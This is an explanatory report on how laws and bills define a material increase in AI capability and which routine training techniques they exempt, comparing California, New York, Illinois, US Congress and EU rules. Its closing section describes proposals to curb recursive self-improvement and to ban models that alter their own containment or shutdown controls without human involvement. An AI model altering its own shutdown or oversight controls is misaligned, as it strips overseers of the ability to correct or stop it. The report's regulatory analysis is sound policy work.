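# Defining a material increase in AI capability, and exempting routine model improvement

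## What is a material capability enhancement, and why define one?

A material capability enhancement is an increase in what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do that is large enough to trigger a legal duty or restriction. Anyone who writes a rule about such increases must decide how to measure them and which ordinary engineering techniques to exempt. An exemption, or carve-out, is a clause stating that a named technique or kind of change does not trigger the rule. Lists of exempt techniques typically include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, hyperparameter search, and retrieval or in-context adaptation.

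Lawmakers need a definition because models change all the time. In *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 counted eight flagship models from Anthropic and six from OpenAI between the start of 2026 and 22 September, or one every 19 days on average. Ten Chinese developers added at least 28 more. Customers switch models almost as fast. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reported data from the hosting company Vercel that put a model's "half-life" in use at six weeks. If a regulator spent three months examining each of the 14 American models, it would have about five examinations under way at any time.

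Developers and hosting companies also change models that are already in service, often without changing the name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 endpoints (the addresses where other software sends its requests) over more than four months. The checks found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them in models whose weights anyone can download, where users might expect more stability. The evidence for each suspected change is a small shift in the probabilities that the model assigns to its next word, which does not show whether the model became more capable.

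A model's behaviour can also change a great deal without a change in its capability. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) used a prompt to test how far xAI's model Grok 4 would endorse ethnonationalist pseudo-science. On the public website, its average score rose from 33.2 to 71.0 within two weeks, with no documented change of version, while its score through the programming interface stayed at 24.8. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a similar result from Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Users have good reason to care about such shifts, but neither result is evidence that the model had gained a capability, so a rule about capability would not cover them.

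Most new models are modest improvements, but occasionally a modest improvement has a large effect. *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (2026), by the programmer Simon Willison, describes Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, both from November 2025, as incremental improvements that crossed "an invisible line". Coding agents, which are programs that use a model to write and run software, went from often making mistakes to being reliable enough for daily work, a change that the version numbers did not indicate.

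### The stages of a model's life

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to an input. Developers first set the weights in pretraining, when the model learns to predict huge amounts of text, images or sound. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but is still unrefined.

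Post-training covers all the training that follows pre-training. Developers usually alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications. They then connect it to other components, such as a chat window, web access and a filter for harmful content, to make an AI system. For example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI has built from several models. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as its trained parameters (the weights) and its architecture, the structure that connects them. It counts everything else, including the interface, as part of the system.

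After releasing a model, developers fine-tune it again or give it access to databases of recent facts, which spares them from repeating pretraining. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes made after release into three layers: the model layer covers changes to the weights; the system layer covers standing instructions, filters, retrieval and access to tools; and the surface layer covers differences between a company's chatbot and its programming interface. The paper finds that governance frameworks concentrate on the model layer, although many changes happen in the system layer, and that the frameworks often refer to "material" or "substantial" change without clearly defining when new tests or disclosures are due.

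### The techniques that rules commonly exempt

**Fine-tuning** is further training of an existing model on a smaller or more specific set of data. A hospital might train a general model on radiological images so that it reads scans better. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) point out in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* that engineers use the term for updating every weight, for updating some layers while freezing the rest, and for training a small add-on. They also note that the EU AI Act contains no technical definition of it. An exemption for "fine-tuning" that doesn't define the term could cover either an afternoon's adjustment or a training run of several months.

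**Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** trains a model to give answers that people prefer. For example, raters see two replies to a customer's complaint and pick the courteous one that solves the problem. Over many such choices, the model comes to write more replies of that sort. Developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or code runs. A rule that exempts "reinforcement learning" exempts both techniques, while one that exempts only "reinforcement learning from human feedback" still covers the second, which developers use to make models better at mathematics and programming.

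**Hyperparameter search** means trying different training settings and keeping those that work best. For example, the learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model's weights. A team building a spam filter might train five versions, each with a different learning rate, and keep the one that catches the most spam. Developers can run these searches during pretraining as well as afterwards, so an exemption for hyperparameter search also covers the stage when a model acquires most of its knowledge.

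**Retrieval and in-context adaptation** change a model's input without changing its weights. In retrieval, for example, an airline's chatbot looks up the current baggage rules before it answers. In in-context adaptation, a user might paste in three old emails and ask for a fourth in the same style. The effect lasts only as long as the material stays in the input, though a company can supply the same documents with every request for years.

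The case for exempting routine model improvement is that thousands of businesses do it every day, mostly to fit an existing model to a job. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) cites research in which fine-tuning mainly enhanced abilities that a model already had, but it also describes how a developer could use fine-tuning to get around a legal threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that capability gains increasingly come from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use. An exemption list that seemed to cover only minor adjustments a few years ago therefore now covers part of the main work of making models more capable.

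### A threshold and a list of exemptions

A rule on material capability enhancement has two parts, a threshold and a list of exempt techniques. The threshold applies to the increase in a model's results over those of a baseline, which is an earlier model or version, on chosen benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule). Increases that come from the exempt techniques don't count.

Lawyers have argued for both clear thresholds and exemptions, though mostly for rules based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, advised a California working group to pair compute thresholds with carve-outs and exemptions. In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn argue for bright lines because a qualitative test with many parts "would create too much uncertainty and chill innovation". They are dissatisfied with compute as the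 line, however, because it measures only one ingredient of training and more efficient methods keep weakening its link to ability. Benchmark scores track ability more closely, but somebody has to run the tests and trust the results.

How precise the threshold needs to be depends on what happens to a developer who crosses it. The mildest consequence is a duty to notify a regulator. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that providers in the EU have two weeks to tell the European Commission that a model has reached a set amount of training compute, or that they expect it to. A requirement to run new tests is more burdensome. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) interprets a "substantial modification" of a high-risk AI system under the EU AI Act as creating a "new" system that needs a new conformity assessment, the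 formal check against the Act's requirements.

A licence or approval requirement goes further than a notice rule, because the developer has to wait for an answer. Regulators can reduce the waiting by approving routine changes in advance. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration can authorise a plan of future changes together with a medical device, so that retraining within the plan needs no new submission. The strictest rules ban or limit development itself. Two California state senators introduced legislation in December 2026 to slow the use of AI systems to improve AI systems, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). A false alarm under a notice rule means some extra paperwork for the developer. Under a ban, the developer could lose a year's work, though failing to detect a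 real increase could be worse.

### An illustrative clause

The following wording is an illustration and comes from no law or bill.

> A developer may not release a model that exceeds **[baseline model]** on **[benchmarks]** by **[size of increase]** or more until the regulator approves the release. This section does not apply to an increase that results solely from **[exempt techniques]**.

All the difficulty is in the four blanks.

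Whether an increase is material depends on the baseline model. Suppose an increase of ten points requires approval, and a developer releases five models in a row, each four points better than the last. If the baseline is the previous release, the developer gains 20 points without ever needing approval. If it is the model that preceded the series, the third release crosses the line. Testers must also be able to find the baseline model again. Abraham and Bucknall looked at nine companies that offer models through a programming interface, and only two published a central list of the dated versions to which general names such as "gpt-5" currently point. A clause that named "deepseek-chat" as the baseline would not fix a single model, because that name has stayed in continuous service since May 2024 while the model behind it has gone through several versions.

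The choice of benchmarks determines which abilities count. A model could become much better at breaking into computers without gaining a point on a test of school mathematics. A benchmark also needs room above the baseline score, because if the baseline model already scores 95 out of 100, no successor can beat it by ten points, however capable it is.

The obvious unit for the size of a capability increase is points on a test. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists another, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the extra training compute the original model would have needed to improve by the same amount. This unit puts very different modifications on one scale, but the paper warns that the gain is hard to measure and interpret, and that any cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary. A cut-off in test points would be somewhat arbitrary too.

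*Which techniques are exempt?* The drafter must define each technique and also choose the words that link it to the increase. A new flagship model normally combines fresh pretraining with fine-tuning and RLHF, so an exemption for increases that result "solely" from exempt techniques would not help its developer. If the exemption instead applies "to the extent that" the increase results from those techniques, the developer may subtract their share of the gain, but someone must calculate that share. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026), a handbook of legal definitions, makes the general point that a few words can substantially alter how far a regulation reaches.

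### Coverage, newness and restriction

Discussions of these rules often run together three questions that can have different answers for the same model.

Deciding whether a rule covers a model at all involves one model at one moment, so it needs no baseline. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, discusses elements that a definition might use, including technical inputs, capability metrics and the setting in which a model operates. California's SB 53 uses a technical input, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the copy of the text on the legal site Counsel Stack, that count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications". SB 53 therefore counts techniques that an enhancement rule would typically exempt.

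Whether a changed model counts as new usually decides who owes which duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, as summarised in the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), anything the original provider does after the start of the large pretraining run belongs to the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. A different company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only in what the European Commission's *General FAQ* calls "exceptional circumstances", when it uses more than one-third of the original training compute. Neither test measures what the model can do. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, mentions institutions whose fine-tuning quickly had a material effect on capabilities with modest data and far less than a third of the compute.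 This is a practitioners' anecdote with no named cases, but it illustrates how a model can be much more capable without being legally new.

*Is the increase itself restricted?* If so, the rule needs a baseline for comparison and a view about which kinds of progress are ordinary. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson addresses one version of this problem, how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems improve AI systems, and each generation is better able to improve the next.

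Suppose a developer fine-tunes its flagship model, which is above the California compute threshold, and gains 15 points on the relevant benchmark. The fine-tuned model is covered in California but is not new in the EU, because the original provider did the fine-tuning. Under the illustrative clause with a ten-point threshold, the developer needs approval to release it unless fine-tuning is on the exemption list. If the developer pretrains a cheaper replacement from scratch, again above the compute threshold, and it scores exactly the same as the old model, the replacement is covered and new, but there is no capability increase to restrict. A drafter who used the test for newness to control growth in capability would restrict the replacement but not the fine-tuned model.

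## When do existing laws treat a changed model as new or modified?

The rules that California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have enacted for changed models rely on training compute, a system's purpose, or whether someone has "substantially modified" a model. None of them makes a duty depend on a rise in benchmark scores. The three states' frontier laws do not define "substantially modified", and all three count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the compute threshold.

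### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts later training towards its frontier model threshold of 10^26 operations, so a model can become one long after pretraining. For example, if a developer pretrains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. The model is now a frontier model, whether or not the extra training improved it.

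The total also includes the compute used to train the model that a developer started from. A start-up that downloads a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it for an afternoon therefore seems to have a frontier model. The start-up probably doesn't become a "frontier developer", because that definition covers a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The natural reading is that only the start-up's own compute counts, and it used very little. The wording leaves some doubt, however, because the threshold it refers to includes the original training run.

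SB 53 covers models based on compute, but it uses a different test for when a developer must issue a new transparency report. The report is due on or before the day the developer deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version" of an existing one. It covers basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk.

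The Act does not define "substantially modified". It requires each large developer to publish a safety framework that includes how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a report. Smaller frontier developers also owe the basic report but need not publish how they decide when one is due. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them some reason to write a loose test and keep to it. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) finds that companies can technically comply with documents that reveal little, and gives xAI's "barebones framework" as an example.

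SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a developer does not need a transparency report for an improvement it keeps in-house. The state may still learn of the improvement, because large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

California's law confusingly uses "material modification" in two senses and defines neither. Material modifications to a model add to its compute total, while a material modification to a safety framework obliges the developer to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the term is undefined in the second use. Each year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier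 developer", taking into account whether outsiders can verify them. This requirement does not cover the term "substantially modified".

An older California law, on training-data transparency, requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data when they release a system or substantially modify one. The August 2024 text defines a substantial modification as a new version, release or other update that "materially changes its functionality or performance", and expressly includes the results of retraining and fine-tuning (California Legislature, 2024). This is closer to a capability trigger than anything in SB 53, but it doesn't specify a test, baseline or size of change. A change in functionality alone is enough, so a chatbot that gained the ability to accept photographs might qualify without becoming better at anything it already did.

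### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), as originally passed in 2025, went further than California's law by also covering models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate the outputs of another. A model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model itself if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. A model could therefore be covered because of the model it was distilled from, even if its own training had used relatively little compute.

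The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) removes the distillation provision by repealing the whole article. Its new definition matches California's, including the words on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the final law follows California on which models it covers. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

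The new definition does not require a developer to add the original model's compute to that of a distilled copy. If a developer uses 10^25 operations to train a small model from scratch on a frontier model's answers, the small model appears to fall outside the law, even if it can do most of what the frontier model can. If the developer instead used the same 10^25 operations to fine-tune the frontier model, the result would be covered.

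New York also uses California's "substantially modified" trigger and leaves the test to the developer's framework, but its wording is slightly stricter. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the question, while a California framework need only describe how the developer "approaches" it. Bullock adds that New York's financial regulator has some rulemaking authority that it could use to strengthen the transparency requirements. California's act gives no agency comparable power over the meaning of "substantially modified".

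In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact such a law. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, it uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and counts later training in the same way. The engrossed bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), repeats the "substantially modified" trigger. The main difference, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), is that developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance each year. Under the engrossed bill, the audit covers the reporting duty, so the auditor could find that a developer substantially modified a model and published nothing, but would still be relying on the developer's own interpretation of "substantially".

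### Two meanings of "substantial modification" in the FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would have a federal official decide when a changed model counts as new or modified. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), with sponsors from both parties. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was introduced on 23 July and referred to two committees the same day.

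The bill uses "substantial modification" in two inconsistent senses. Its definition of a frontier model follows California's but replaces "material" with "substantial". That definition counts compute from the original training run and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification". The word "other" implies that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are themselves substantial modifications. But the bill defines the term as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are letting customers fine-tune a model, releasing the model's weights and adding a feature.

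None of these examples requires the developer to train anything. Releasing the weights of an existing model uses no training compute, so it would add nothing to the total. Continued pretraining uses a great deal of compute, but it changes the model rather than its deployment. If the statutory definition governs the compute clause, a developer could argue that continued pretraining doesn't count because it is not fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or a "substantial modification".

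A court could avoid this problem because the definition applies "with respect to a frontier model", while the compute clause concerns changes to "a preceding foundation model", which may not yet have reached the frontier threshold. If the preceding model has reached it, the argument makes no difference, because the original run alone exceeds 10^26 operations. The ambiguity therefore matters only for models that start below the threshold and cross it through later training, which are the models a cumulative total is meant to cover.

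The reporting duty has a more serious gap. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a model that is "new or includes a substantial modification". A company could spend two months on reinforcement learning, greatly improve its model's hacking skills, and serve the result at the same address under the same name. Nothing about the deployment would have changed, so the update would be hard to describe as a substantial modification. The company would have to publish a report only if the updated model is "new", which the bill doesn't define. Most people would probably call it new, but a developer that wanted to avoid a report could argue that it isn't.

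A definition based on deployment makes sense for some risks. When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can remove its safeguards, and the danger can rise sharply while the model's capability stays the same. A rule based only on capability would miss that increase. The FRONTIER Act covers it well, but its deployment-based definition covers improvements in the model itself less well.

The bill gives the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days from enactment to set criteria for what counts as a substantial modification. Large developers must explain how they apply the term in their published frameworks, but they have at least a year to publish them, so the criteria should come first. The regulations could state, for example, that a large gain in hacking ability always requires a new risk assessment. But a regulation can only interpret the statute, and a gain in ability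 is not obviously a change in "how such model is deployed". Discussing the audit rules in an earlier draft by two of the same sponsors, Bullock warns that courts have recently been sceptical of agencies that read their powers broadly.

That earlier draft used the words in a third way, to mean a change to the model. As Bullock quotes it, the development of a model included "training, fine-tuning, or otherwise substantially modifying the weights or other parameters". Most of the conflict would be removed if the FRONTIER Act used similar words in its compute clause and kept "substantial modification" for changes in deployment.

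### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act also uses the term "substantial modification", but for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help to diagnose patients. Under Article 3(23), a change qualifies if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and if it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

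Under the AI Act, changes to a system are judged against what its original assessment documented. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses the system to assess existing staff for promotion, gives it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a tool that analyses applicants' videos. These changes are likely to amount to a substantial modification unless the original assessment anticipated them.

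Routine updates are harder to classify. If the retailer retrains the system every year on the latest applications, its accuracy may shift between demographic groups, even though the data are of the same kind. The vendor may also replace the underlying language model with a newer one that predicts much better. The second case is closest to a material capability enhancement, but the size of the improvement doesn't determine how the update is classified. Schnurr's answer depends on whether the original assessment anticipated such an update or whether the Act's exemption for continuous learning applies.

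This exemption, in Article 43(4) of the AI Act, covers systems that keep learning after they reach the market. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the initial assessment. The Act exempts these planned changes whatever technique the provider uses, whereas an enhancement rule would exempt fine-tuning as a technique. Providers therefore have what Schnurr calls a strategic choice about how broadly to describe their systems at the start. A broad description takes more work to justify but leaves room for later updates.

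A planned update to one system can still make another system perform worse. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery and another to raise the alarm if they deteriorate afterwards. The first provider recalibrates its system under a plan declared in advance, and the scores become more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives scores on a different scale from those used in its validation, so it may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Considered separately, neither system has undergone a substantial modification.

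A change of purpose can create new duties without any technical change. A company that uses a general chatbot's API to filter CVs becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, even if it has only written a prompt. Under an enhancement rule, writing that prompt would count as in-context adaptation, one of the techniques usually exempted.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Schnurr reported in June 2026 that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

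### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have no initial conformity assessment to serve as a baseline. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training compute instead, though the Commission acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for a model's generality and capabilities. Compute is practical because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

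The one-third threshold for companies that modify someone else's model is a proxy for a broader test. Freshfields explains that the test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and that the Commission assumes it does when the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute.

For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the modifier would need to use more than 2 × 10^25 to become a provider, which is far beyond ordinary fine-tuning. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at one-third of 10^25 for models with systemic risk and one-third of 10^23 for others. A company that used 4 × 10^24 operations to modify our example model would therefore become a provider if it knew nothing about the original training, but not if it knew the true figure,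 so modifiers have a good reason to ask for that figure.

The Commission first considered a threshold of about 3 × 10^21 operations, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. That is several thousand times lower than the final rule requires in our example. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson explains that small changes are exempt because many European businesses modify existing models rather than develop their own, and should not be "unduly burdened". Orrick notes that even when a change exceeds the threshold, the modifier's duties cover only the modification.

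The one-third threshold does not apply to the original provider, but the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations in total carries systemic risk. Recital 111 counts pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning toward that total if they happen before deployment. Fine-tuning by the original provider can therefore bring a model into the strictest class.

A provider in that class must keep assessing its model's risks. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, describes when to reassess them. Signatories write a safety and security report for each model and update it when they have reason to believe that their case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. The Code's examples include serious incidents, material changes in how people use the model, and material changes in its capabilities,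 whether from further post-training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it should finish updating the report before putting the changed model on the market. Signatories should also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model hasn't changed. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a separate section for these updates.

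The Code comes closest of these texts to a rule on material capability enhancement. Unlike the usual exemptions, it treats post-training as a typical cause of material change. It sets no numerical threshold, and each signatory judges what is material, subject to scrutiny by the AI Office.

### SB 1047 and the benchmark test that California dropped

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have imposed safety duties on developers before they began training. Its early drafts covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024, "as assessed using benchmarks commonly used" for leading models. The amended text of 5 June 2024 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) deleted the benchmark test and added a minimum training cost of $100 million.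 It also replaced a comparison of benchmark scores in the exemption rules with the phrase "equal or lesser general capability".

The same amendment added a rule that a fine-tuned model counted as a mere derivative of the original unless the fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the original training compute. The final bill replaced the percentage with a fixed amount, covering models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. A fixed amount is easier to apply, because whoever fine-tunes the model doesn't need to know how much compute the original developer used.

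SB 1047 handled smaller changes in a way that none of the enacted laws has copied. It defined "posttraining modification" very broadly, to include more training, access to tools or data, and the removal of safeguards. The June text would have required developers to allow for such modifications when they tested the original model, and to leave a margin for safety. If the margin was large enough, later improvements would have needed neither an exemption nor a new trigger. It is doubtful that anyone could have estimated that margin in advance, given how much models have since gained from post-training.

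### Whether any enacted law uses a benchmark increase

None of the enacted laws compared here uses benchmark gains to decide whether a changed model is new or modified. The AI Act uses benchmarks to judge a model's level instead. Article 51 allows regulators to consider them when deciding whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. A model that rose from 40 to 70 points would be unaffected if the leading models scored 90, while one that rose from 88 to 91 might enter the strictest class. The Commission has also left open the use of benchmarks to decide whether a model is general-purpose, which again concerns coverage rather than improvement.

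Anyone drafting a benchmark-based rule, for example in a bill on self-improving AI, can borrow a compute threshold or a reporting duty from existing law, but existing law offers no tested way to measure an increase in capability.

| Text | Status | What it measures | Does fine-tuning count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force | Compute for coverage; the developer's own test of "substantially modified" for reports | Yes, towards compute; for reports, the developer decides |
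| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California |
| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, Illinois | Signed July 2026 | As in California, with a yearly audit | As in California |
| Training-data transparency law, California | In force | Material change in functionality or performance, with no set test | Yes, if the change is material |
| FRONTIER Act, US Congress | Bill | Compute for coverage; change in deployment and catastrophic risk for reports | Yes, towards compute; for reports, only if the model is "new" or its deployment changes significantly |
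| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Enacted; duties start in 2027 and 2028 | Unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | Yes, if it meets those conditions |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | In force | Compute or high-impact capabilities | Yes, towards compute, if it happens before deployment |
| Commission guidelines, EU | Non-binding | Compute used by a downstream developer | Only above one-third of the original compute; never for the original provider |
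| Code of Practice, EU | Voluntary | Material change in capability, use or risk | Yes, if the change is material |
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in 2024 | Compute and cost | In the final bill, from 3 × 10^25 operations and above $10 million |

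## What do bills on self-improving AI restrict, and why do they exempt routine techniques?

Of the four main American proposals of 2026 on self-improving or superhuman AI, one would limit research computing and the internal use of new models, two would temporarily halt self-improvement, and one would ban AI above a certain level of ability. The published descriptions of three of them mention no benchmark test for a material capability enhancement and no exemption for fine-tuning, RLHF, hyperparameter search or retrieval. News reports on the fourth, California's SB 11, give its purpose but not its definitions. Routine techniques still matter to all four, because each proposal has to leave some ordinary AI work legal, and engineers will have to guess what is allowed wherever the wording is unclear.

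### SB 27: limits on compute and pace

California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* lists its sponsors as Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* reports that the session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027. The bill's terms could therefore still change a good deal.

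SB 27 targets the pace of research rather than the size of any one improvement. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe two limits that would start on 1 April 2027. They support the bill and advised the Secure AI Project on it, but criticise several of its provisions.

One limit is a cap on the share of computing power that a "very large frontier developer" may devote to frontier research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The term covers companies that have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months, counting both compute and pay. The bill leaves the percentage blank. If it were 40 percent, a developer with 500,000 identical chips could use 200,000 of them for research. Buying another 500,000 would raise that to 400,000, so the cap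 would limit the share of computing power used for research but not the total amount.

This description of the cap exempts no technique. A hyperparameter search for a developer's next flagship model counts towards the cap as an experiment, and fine-tuning and RLHF count as training.

The other limit is a delay before a developer can use a new frontier model to automate frontier research. The delay runs for a set period from the last change to the model's weights. During that period, the developer may still train the model further, evaluate it, serve it to customers or run it for safety and security. The bill doesn't yet specify the length of the delay. If it were 90 days and training finished on 1 May, customers could use the model at once, but the company's researchers could not use it to automate their work until 30 July. If the developer fine-tuned the model on 1 July to correct a flaw,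 its researchers could not use the corrected version this way until 29 September. They could presumably keep using an older version whose weights had not changed.

Fine-tuning therefore restarts the delay. Retrieval and in-context adaptation don't, because they don't change the weights. The delay's exemptions depend on what the developer uses the model for, not on the technique that produced it.

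As Lifland and colleagues paraphrase the rule, the developer also may not use the model's output to "materially improve" frontier architectures or training processes during the delay. Hyperparameter search can improve a training process, but if the model suggests a learning rate that makes training 1 percent cheaper, it's unclear whether that improvement is material. Lifland and colleagues like the basic definition of the delay but think it may need to be more specific to be enforceable.

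Both limits exempt models trained with 10^25 operations or fewer. Lifland and colleagues want this exemption removed or revised, because a newly trained model below that threshold can probably outperform the older, larger models that would still be available during a delay of several months. The exemption is also hard to justify as relief for small companies, because the limits already apply only to developers that spend over $1 billion a year on frontier research.

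The closest SB 27 comes to a rule on material capability enhancement is in the powers it gives the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services from July 2027. Focal News reports that if the office found that AI was advancing at a pace that might threaten security or developers' control of their systems, it could limit frontier research, restrict the use of AI to automate that research, or delay internal deployment. In *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill's text, Mowshowitz (2026) sees potential for speed limits and even "absolute limits on capability advancement".

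An office setting such a limit would have to fill in the same four blanks as the illustrative clause. The bill would give it some evidence by requiring very large developers to publish reports on their models' capabilities, how they divide their computing power, and staff surveys that cover how much AI speeds up their work. But independent verification of these reports would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

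Becker's stated reason for the bill is the potential for "explosive growth in capabilities" that people could not control (Focal News, *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills*, 2026). A cap on research compute would slow that growth without anyone having to measure it, but it would also slow research that posed no such danger.

### SB 11 and the missing list of exemptions

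Mowshowitz describes SB 11, which lawmakers introduced the same day, as an outright moratorium. Focal News reports that a bill from State Senator Jerry McNerney would temporarily pause development of recursive self-improvement technology, and KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) also mentions a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Neither report gives a bill number, but both probably refer to SB 11.

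The effect of such a pause would depend on how the law defined self-improvement. Suppose a coding agent fixes a bug in the software that will train its successor, an engineer accepts the change, and it raises the successor's score by two points. An AI system has helped to improve another, but programmers use coding agents to fix bugs every day. To avoid banning such routine fixes, a moratorium needs either a narrow definition of recursive self-improvement or a list of permitted work. A benchmark threshold combined with exempt techniques would serve that purpose, but the news reports don't show whether SB 11 contains this combination.

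An "Artificial Intelligence Autonomous Development Moratorium Act" appeared in Lance Eliot's *Forbes* column of 9 June 2026, six months before SB 11. The title matches none of the four proposals. Unless a sponsor and bill number can be found, it is safer to treat the text as a columnist's sample than as proposed law. Its wording should not be used to infer what SB 11 contains.

### The proposals in Congress

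Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would ban, nationally, models that recursively self-improve and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal guardrails existed and an agency approved the activity. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reported on 29 September that Khanna planned to introduce the bill and had shared a summary with CNBC.

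Both parts of the ban concern what a model does. A model that rewrote its own shutdown controls would be illegal even if it got no better at anything, so that part requires no capability baseline. Self-improvement is harder to define because people and AI systems share the work. If an AI agent writes most of the training code for its successor and an engineer approves each change, people would disagree about whether the result is self-improvement or ordinary engineering with good tools.

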